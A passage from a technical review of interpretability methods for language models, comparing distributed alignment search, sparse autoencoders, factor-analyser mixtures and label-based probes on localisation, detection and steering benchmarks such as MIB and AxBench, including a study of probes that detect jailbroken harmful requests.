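The toy layer shows why a mask over neurons can do worse than DAS. If we rotated the first two axes by 45 degrees, the output would depend on both of the first two neurons. A mask could then transfer all of the relevant activation only by copying both neurons, which would also copy irrelevant activation. The extra copying would be harmless if only this output mattered, but the city task penalises it. DAS could avoid it by learning the rotated direction and copying only the activation along that direction.

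How far masked neurons fall behind DAS varies a lot. For a city's country, they came within two points. In Llama, they came within three points for the continent (80 against 83) but were 18 points behind for the position of the right option (73 against 91). On the sentences about Mary and John, the methods were practically tied for the position of the repeated name, with errors of 2.20 for DAS, 2.22 for masked neurons and 2.24 for masked PCA components.

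The scores for SAEs are disappointing. For the position of the right option, swapping masked SAE entries scored 12 points lower than swapping the whole vector. This is probably because the SAE method keeps the base input's reconstruction error, so whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct isn't swapped, and part of the old position may remain. These SAEs were also trained on general text and weren't adapted to the task.

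Masks over neurons did at least as well as the other two kinds of mask on most tasks. This doesn't show that neurons are good units, because most of these "neurons" are arbitrary axes of the residual stream. A mask over the axes of a random rotation might do just as well, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

Best-layer scores also overstate how well every method works, since the researchers tried several token positions in every layer and kept the best combination. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 77 for the position of the right option, against 63 for masked neurons and about 51 for the other two masks, so it found the variable in many more places. The best-layer score is uninformative for the answer letter, because the vector at the last token of the last layer already encodes the prediction, and swapping the whole vector scores 100%. Each multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions,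 so the nine-point gap between DAS and masked neurons is much less certain than the 28-point gap between DAS and the SAE.

### The carried digit

DAS leads in every column of the table except the last. The masks score eight or nine points higher there, but all the scores are near chance, so this doesn't mean that the masks found the carried digit. In Llama the methods ranked in their usual order, with 65 for DAS, 58 for masked neurons and 55 or 56 for the other masks, but *MIB* describes even this as only a faint sign of success.

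Half of the pairs differ in the carried digit but are otherwise closely matched, such as 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the first sum should give 82, but so would copying the whole answer from the second. The other half are random, such as 17 + 25 = 42 and 30 + 47 = 77, where removing the carry should give 32 and copying the answer would give 77. A swap that copied the whole answer would therefore score about 50% overall without isolating the carried digit.

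On the matched pairs alone, DAS appeared to find the carried digit in Llama's middle layers, at the last token, but it failed completely on the random pairs. The researchers conclude that the subspace probably held the tens digit of the answer, which always changes along with the carry in the matched pairs.

Gemma may do worse because it splits numbers into separate digits, while Llama reads and writes these numbers as single tokens. The other possible explanations are the same as for Dalton's search in Olmo 3.

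### Mixtures of factor analysers

A method from 2026 challenges the idea that DAS is a ceiling. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers, which assumes that each activation vector comes from one of $K$ regions, each with its own small subspace, and has the form

$$a = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are the main directions of variation inside it, $z$ holds the coordinates along those directions, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise in each activation. Training fits the centres, directions and noise levels to make the observed activation vectors most likely, without using labels or outputs. The model identifies a subspace for each region but no particular directions inside it.

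For example, one region of Llama's activation space contains activations for the word "National". Moving activations towards the region's centre makes words such as "Museum" and "Association" more likely, while directions within the region separate sports leagues from political committees.

To locate a variable, Shafran and colleagues learned a mask over the regions and their coordinates, much as *MIB* does for SAE entries. The method is therefore activation-only in how it finds its directions but not in how it selects them. The table compares its best-layer scores with two sets of figures for DAS, those that Shafran and colleagues give and those in the benchmark paper:

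| Variable and model | Mixture | DAS, in Shafran and colleagues | DAS, in *MIB* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 85.7 | 84.2 | 85 |
| Continent, Llama | 81.6 | 81.1 | 83 |
| Country, Gemma | 60.0 | 67.7 | 67 |
| Country, Llama | 62.8 | 64.1 | 64 |
| Language, Gemma | 64.0 | 69.7 | 70 |
| Language, Llama | 67.3 | 69.1 | 70 |
| Position of the right option, Gemma | 80.2 | 92.0 | 93 |
| Position of the right option, Llama | 70.5 | 91.7 | 91 |

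The mixture clearly beats masked SAE entries on all of these tests and comes surprisingly close to DAS on the cities. It is less certain that the mixture ever beats DAS. Its lead on continents is 1.5 points in Gemma and half a point in Llama, and the lead in Llama disappears if we use the benchmark's own figure for DAS. Shafran and colleagues say they took the other methods' scores from the benchmark paper, but some of their numbers differ from the paper's by up to three points.

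The conditions don't fully match either. Shafran and colleagues fitted their mixtures on the benchmark's training examples, scored them on its validation examples, and reported the best of several combinations of region count and subspace size. Choosing settings by the same scores that are reported makes a method look somewhat better than it is. The benchmark paper doesn't state which examples its results table uses, and it says that nobody searched exhaustively for good baseline settings. These differences could easily produce a one-point lead.

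The comparison with SAEs is less fair because the mixtures were trained on the task's own prompts, while the SAEs were existing ones made for general text. An SAE trained on the same prompts would have been a fairer baseline.

It's also unclear how much the regions contribute, because the results differ by task. On the city task, a single factor analyser, which has only one region, scored the same as the mixture. On multiple choice, the single analyser scored 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama, about what a swap with no effect would score. So the regions matter for finding the position of the right option, but not for the strong results on cities.

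In another ablation, the mask could select only the regions' centres. Scores on cities hardly changed (86, 64 and 59 for continent, language and country in Gemma), while the score on multiple choice fell from 80 to 39. Shafran and colleagues infer that facts about cities depend mainly on which region an activation vector is in. But a single analyser, whose one centre is the same for every input, did equally well. The facts must be recoverable both with and without information about the region, so the scores are only weak evidence of whether the model uses the region.

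In Llama, the mixture scores 81 or 82% for the continent in every layer from 14 to the last. Masked SAE entries peak at 71% and then settle at about 62.5% in the last eight layers, which is probably the score for a swap with no effect. We would expect this decline, since the last layers have little computation left in which a fact about a city could still change the answer. It isn't clear why the mixture's score doesn't decline too, which would be worth knowing before treating that score as evidence of where the model stores the fact.

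Shafran and colleagues also tried steering. They gave the models the opening "I think that" and moved the activations part of the way towards a region's centre:

$$a_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\mu_k .$$

A language model then judged how well the text expressed the region's theme and how fluent it was. The test covered 250 random regions per setting and, for comparison, 250 random SAE entries, which were added to the activations in the usual way. The median score of the regions was about twice that of the SAE entries in Gemma and a third higher in Llama, although one of the two Llama layers did not show the advantage. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better than both the regions and the SAE entries.

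The advantage came from expressing the theme more strongly, as the text was slightly less fluent. It also depended on how the centres were used. In one Gemma layer, adding a centre to the activations scored 0.124 on average, while moving the activations towards it scored 0.24, which makes sense because a centre is a location and not a direction. The SAE entries in the same experiment averaged 0.195 with their better method, so the difference in averages was smaller than the medians suggest. The centres and the SAE entries were also used to steer towards different themes, taken from the centres' own regions or from the entries themselves, and some themes are easier to write about than others.

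### Nonlinear changes to DAS

The largest published gains over the benchmark's DAS scores came from a shared task later in 2025, in which teams submitted methods to the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered the part on causal variables, with two variants of DAS. One passes the rotated coordinates through the function $\tanh$, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The other adds a small neural network before the $\tanh$ during training.

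These are the best-layer scores for Llama:

| Variable | DAS | With $\tanh$ | With network and $\tanh$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Country | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Language | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Position of the right option | 91 | – | 94 |
| Carried digit | 65 | 65 | – |

The 15-point gain for the country is large, and it means that the original DAS scores were not the highest possible. The team submitted nothing for Gemma. In Qwen, DAS had already reached 100% for the position of the right option.

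The network added almost nothing to the plain $\tanh$, and applying a function to each coordinate separately can't change a swap if the method then inverts the function exactly. If $t$ is one rotated coordinate, replacing $\tanh(t_{\text{base}})$ with $\tanh(t_{\text{source}})$ and inverting gives $t_{\text{source}}$, just as ordinary DAS would. So if the inversion is exact, the gain must come from something else, such as easier training or a better choice of dimensions, and the original search missed a good linear subspace. The gain would then not be evidence that the model stores facts about cities nonlinearly.

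If the inversion isn't exact, the swap may push activations to values the network never produces, and a higher score could then reflect a path the network doesn't normally use. Arad and colleagues raise a related worry, that the map in the more flexible variant might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. They cite the proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently powerful map can align any network with any algorithm, and they ask for more controls. Two obvious controls would be training the same variants on a network with random weights and testing whether the subspaces transfer to differently worded prompts.

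The results for the carried digit are somewhat reassuring on this point. A map that could compute any variable on its own should have been able to compute the carried digit, but the $\tanh$ variant did no better than DAS. However, the worry applies mainly to the variant with the network, which the team didn't submit for this task.

### Dictionaries built from labels

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret without knowing the best score a dictionary could get. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) therefore builds a dictionary by hand for a task that researchers understand well, and uses it as a standard for SAEs. The task again uses the sentences about Mary and John, and the model is GPT-2 Small.

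They describe each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then approximate the output of an attention head as

$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average over all sentences. Each vector is the average for one value of an attribute minus the overall average, for example

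$$u_{\text{recipient = Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient = Mary}] - \bar a .$$

Suppose a head's two activations average $(1, 0)$ over all sentences, $(3, 1)$ when Mary is the recipient and $(0, 2)$ when Mike is. Subtracting the overall average gives the vectors $(2, 1)$ for Mary and $(-1, 2)$ for Mike. To change the recipient from Mary to Mike, we subtract Mary's vector and add Mike's. This shifts the activations by $(-3, 1)$ and leaves the other attributes' vectors unchanged.

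This is a label-based method, closely related to the difference of class means. It uses the model's output only to test the vectors, not to compute them. Makelov and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the vectors for an attribute shrink to zero if the activations don't encode it linearly. The choice of attributes matters a lot, and they took theirs from earlier research on how GPT-2 solves the task. Each vector always has the same strength, unlike an SAE entry. This is reasonable for names, since a recipient either is Mary or isn't.

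They compare dictionaries in three ways, each time intervening on a whole group of attention heads with a shared role:

1. For approximation, they replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. They also do the reverse, keeping only the average and whatever the reconstruction misses, to see whether the preference disappears.
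2. For control, they edit one attribute by exchanging a few dictionary entries and check whether the model behaves as if the sentence itself had changed. They choose the entries by how well the edit works, without asking what the entries mean.
3. For interpretability, they match each SAE entry to an attribute value, such as "Mary is the recipient", and then test whether edits based on these descriptions have the expected effect.

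The third test uses the F1 score for matching. If Mary is the recipient in 60 sentences, and an entry is active on 30 of those and 10 others, the entry's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.6.

The hand-built dictionary passed all three tests. SAEs also learned interpretable entries for the task, whether trained on these sentences alone or on general web text. Newer SAE types, including TopK SAEs, came close to the hand-built dictionary in separating and editing the attributes, and some edited them about as well.

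This is a much better result for SAEs than the one in *MIB*, but the claim about editing covers only SAEs trained on the task's own sentences. Much of the variation in those sentences comes from the names and their order, so a method that reconstructs activations can hardly avoid representing them. The mixtures of factor analysers had the same advantage on the city task. Choosing the prompts supplies information about the task even if nobody labels them. The standard here is also easier to match than DAS, because averages over labelled sentences aren't trained on the model's output.

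Makelov and colleagues noticed two properties of SAEs that could make selection harder elsewhere. SAEs tend to learn features with large magnitudes first, which is the familiar bias towards whatever varies most. They also often split what looks like a single concept into many entries, so an attribute may have no single entry to select, even when the dictionary as a whole represents it well.

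## Comparisons on detecting and steering a concept

Researchers often only need to detect a concept in a model's activations, such as a user's harmful intent, or steer the model's output towards a topic, neither of which requires locating a variable. A probe trained on labels can detect concepts and sometimes steer outputs, so an SAE is only worth training if it has some advantage over a probe. Three comparisons in 2025 tested for an advantage, and SAEs did worse than simpler methods in all three.

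### Detection on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from simple ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to subtle ones, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and trained probes on the last token's activation vector in layer 20.

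They tried five kinds of predictor on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those strengths. They hoped that if a few entries matched the concept, a probe restricted to those entries would be less likely to learn something irrelevant.

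They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

This design can show whether choosing a method for each task improves results, which an average score for each method can't. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.8 on the other half, while SAE probes do the reverse. Both average 0.85, but someone who could tell in advance which one to use would get 0.9 every time. Choosing the method with the higher test score on each task would overstate the gain. If two methods are equally good and each test score has an independent random error with a standard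 deviation of 0.02, the higher score is too high by 0.011 on average.

The test is biased in both directions. Adding several SAE probes creates more chances to select one that did well on the validation data by luck, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage. The researchers also used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which gives SAEs a slight advantage. SAE probes also did worse in direct comparisons with the baselines, so the selection procedure doesn't explain the result.

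Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage on one dataset for SAE probes that used each entry's highest strength over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried such probes on 60 tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But these SAE probes could use the whole text, while the baselines used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

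### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

Ordinary probes have plenty of data in the main test, so it may be the wrong place to look for a benefit. A dictionary should help most when the labels are too few or too poor to identify a direction on their own. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore varied three things:

- the number of training examples, from 2 to 1,024
- the proportion of positive examples, from 5% to 95%
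- the proportion of training labels that they flipped at random, from none to half.

SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve the average test score in any setting, although the selection procedure chose them for up to 40 tasks when data were scarce or unbalanced. Some of these choices are weak evidence for SAE probes, because with very few examples many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. With flipped labels, the validation data were unreliable too, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. The results with scarce, unbalanced and noisy data were similar on Llama 3.1 8B.

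They also tested eight tasks on texts that differed from the training texts. They changed the language in three tasks, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three more, and used existing, harder versions of the other two. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these texts.

In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single dictionary entry did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the entry responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The entry's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", did not indicate that its response depended on the language.

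Irrelevant entries explain only a small part of the losses. On three of the shifted tasks, the researchers had a language model rank eight selected entries by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top entry raised AUC by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it, and didn't help on the third.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied shifted data on a single practically important task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect requests for harmful help, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. The test set used different collections of requests and jailbreaks that were absent from training. It also contained prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request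 in capital letters without carrying it out.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the 3,850 shifted examples. No single SAE entry could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 entries did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but clearly worse on the shifted ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half that gap.

The team had expected the opposite. A probe with a few meaningful entries should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns than a linear probe, which can draw on thousands of activations.

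To test whether the SAE was discarding relevant information, the team trained linear probes on its reconstruction of the activations. This lowered AUC by only 0.002 on ordinary test data, but by 0.048 on the shifted data. The lost information therefore mattered mainly when the prompts changed, and testing only on ordinary data would have missed it. The concept could also be the cause, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model represents. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no short list of entries that captures it well.

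Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and similar ones from other groups. They still expected SAEs to be useful for some purposes, especially exploring unexplained behaviour.

### AxBench

A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both uses in *AxBench*. For each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, they sampled 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE entries. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and they used 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses as negative examples. The detection test added harder negatives, which use a related word in another sense. If the concept is river banks, for example, a harder negative might mention a savings bank.

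To test steering, the researchers gave Gemma ordinary instructions and changed its activations as it answered. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. For each concept and method, the researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

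These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
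| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

For detection, "prompting" means asking a separate language model whether the concept is present, and for steering it means adding an instruction to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights.

The difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied at detecting concepts. Counting words did nearly as well, so a text's vocabulary was usually enough to detect the concept, and the test was fairly easy.

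The SAEs' poor detection score came mostly from the choice of entry. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and chose the entry that best separated the labelled training examples, AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore contained good detectors for most of the concepts, but many of the descriptions were attached to the wrong entries or were too shallow. But these better detectors did not improve steering. Arad and colleagues later raised the steering scores by selecting entries for their effect on the output.

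The gap between detection and steering was even larger for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, with less than half the steering score of the difference of means. The distinction between weights and patterns would explain this, since part of a probe's weights may only cancel noise.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction $w$ for both jobs. It gives each token $t$ the detection strength $f_t = \max(0, w^\top a_t)$, averages the $k$ largest strengths in the text, and adds that amount of $w$ to every activation vector:

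$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_t + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} f_j\Big)\, w .$$

Training makes the example responses that contain the concept more likely under this change and penalises the strengths outside the top $k$, so the method uses both labels and the model's response. On Gemma 2 2B, ReFT-r1's steering scores in the two layers were 0.63 and 0.51, fairly close to prompting's 0.70 and 0.73. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored only 0.63 and 0.40, while prompting scored 1.07 in both layers.

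### Steering results from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the SAEs' steering scores by replacing the automatic descriptions with human labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the entries that were active on many tokens in posts with that tag and few tokens in other posts. They dropped rare tags, as well as entries with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum.

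In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, steering with entries from several forums worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Leaving out the filter for output effects made little difference, so most entries chosen by tags alone also worked for steering. In AxBench, by contrast, using labels to choose entries didn't help.

However, the comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards forum tags but took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used other concepts. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, so LoRA might have too. They also kept only the 50 best matches, so they tested topics that the dictionary represents well. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that the dictionary doesn't contain it.

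Hsu and colleagues changed the strength of steering instead of the direction. They found a direction $u$ from up to 200 labelled prompts, then learned a vector $s$ and a number $b$ that set the strength separately for each activation vector:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + (s^\top a + b)\,u .$$

Learning $s$ and $b$ took ten examples of the desired output. On 11 tasks, including translation and step-by-step reasoning, using the learned values raised average success by 8 to 21 percentage points compared with steering at a fixed strength, depending on the model. It also did better on average than the fine-tuning methods LoRA and ReFT on three of the four models, but those methods had only the ten output examples, without the labelled prompts.

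These results suggest that the low scores of label-based directions in AxBench may partly reflect the fixed strength. They also show that a probe's weights aren't always worse for steering than a difference of means, as one might conclude from AxBench. At a fixed strength, Hsu and colleagues found that logistic regression did better on two models and the difference of means did better on the other two. The disagreement may arise because in AxBench the model has to work a narrow concept into an unrelated answer, while most of these tasks change how the model answers.

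Another of their experiments makes steering success harder to interpret. With a learned, adaptive strength, even random directions had average success rates of 46 to 72%. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random direction with adaptive strength (72%) did better than a direction found by a recursive feature machine and applied at a fixed strength (65%). Much of the steering success must therefore have come from the learned strength and the later layers' response to it.

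Directions can also steer well but detect poorly. Hsu and colleagues projected activations onto the directions that LoRA and ReFT had learned, and detected the concepts with an average accuracy of 68 to 74%, depending on the model. That was only slightly better than with random directions and far worse than with directions from recursive feature machines.

### Better single entries

Newer kinds of dictionary may narrow the gap in detection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE types released over about 15 months and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that wasn't statistically significant. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain with a method called BeFOND.

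BeFOND estimates the probability that each entry is present and updates these estimates repeatedly, rather than using an encoder to compute the entries' strengths in one pass. Each entry's estimate therefore depends on how much of the activation vector the other entries account for. Suppose two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.8, and the activation vector equals the first direction. Projecting the vector onto each direction gives 1 and 0.8, so the second feature seems to be present too. In BeFOND, once the first entry accounts for the vector, no part of it remains for the second to account for.

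An ordinary SAE can reduce this confusion by learning detection weights that differ from the direction itself, but most types of SAE compute each entry from one fixed projection. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when directions overlap and activations are noisy, one projection generally can't give the exact probability that a feature is present.

BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's training updates to compensate for how rarely some features are active. In ordinary training, the average update to a feature active on one token in 1,000 is 100 times smaller than the average update to an equally inaccurate feature active on one token in ten.

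The researchers trained it on activations from Gemma 2 2B and tested it on 113 classification tasks, using the best single entry for each. With about 524,000 entries, it reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for both the best other SAE trained on the same amount of data and a published SAE trained on 160 times as much. The differences were smaller with five entries per task. The improvement was larger on RAVEL, the benchmark of facts about cities, where it scored 0.827 for changing one attribute without disturbing others, compared with 0.756 for the published SAE.

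Single BeFOND entries are somewhat better for detecting a concept and considerably better for intervening on it than entries from the other dictionaries tested, but BeFOND requires more computation per input. The tests compared it only with other dictionaries, so they don't show whether it would also beat a probe on the raw activations. Choosing the best entry for each task still requires labels.

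### What the labels cost

Label-based methods need separate data for every concept, which is the usual complaint about them. In AxBench, each generated example cost less than \$0.00006, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than one cent. Wu and colleagues also generated data for about 16,000 concepts, as many as a small SAE has entries, which would cost less than \$140 at that price. This weakens the argument that a dictionary saves effort by covering many concepts at once.

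The price applies only to concepts that a language model can illustrate on request. Labels that require an expert, or evidence of what a model was really doing, would cost far more, but none of these comparisons measures how much more. The cost also depends on what the labels are for. Hsu and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no label for a prompt is much cheaper than a complete example of the desired output, which both their method and fine-tuning need for steering.

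A second drawback is that a probe can learn something that merely accompanies the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear case in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE entry separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. When the researchers ran the ordinary logistic probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

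Smith and colleagues found a similar problem by looking at SAE entries. In their training data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector of question marks could be mistaken for a detector of harmful intent. They removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, but we don't know how much because they didn't report a score for the uncleaned data.

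Mistakes in the labels also have a measurable effect. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to label 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority label differed from the original for 25% of the sentences, including "An example of these substances be tobacco," which CoLA labels as grammatical. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE entry matched the majority label most often, a probe with 128 entries came second, and logistic regression did considerably worse, presumably because it had learned some of the errors. But all three were about equally accurate over the full set of sentences, so the single entry must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

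### Concepts that nobody has named

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has labelled. All three 2025 comparisons start from a named concept, so they can't measure how much this limitation matters.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend SAEs on this basis. They accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts, but argue that their strength is in discovering unknown ones. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if it is a familiar idea.

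Their main example is an earlier study, led by Movva, of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text, selected the entries that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, common word sequences or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

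An imperfect SAE entry does less harm in this kind of work. If it misses half the headlines about surprise, a researcher can still notice the theme, label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A detector with the same fault would miss half the cases.

Peng and colleagues also attribute the poor detection results to the fact that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. This is true, and the DeepMind measurements show that the lost information can matter. But when data is scarce, a simpler description can still help a probe even if it contains less information. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for that benefit and didn't find it.

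The headline study also needed labels, in the form of a click rate for each headline. But that one set of labels was enough to search thousands of candidate concepts, whereas training a separate probe for each would have required someone to list and label them first. The benefit also depends on the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues could trace both the punctuation problem and the grammar errors with an ordinary probe, although they had first noticed both through SAE entries.

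The case for discovery therefore has some empirical support, but it comes from particular successes, which don't show how often an SAE misses an important concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of them. If SAEs trained on real models miss anywhere near as many, failing to find a concept in one is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.
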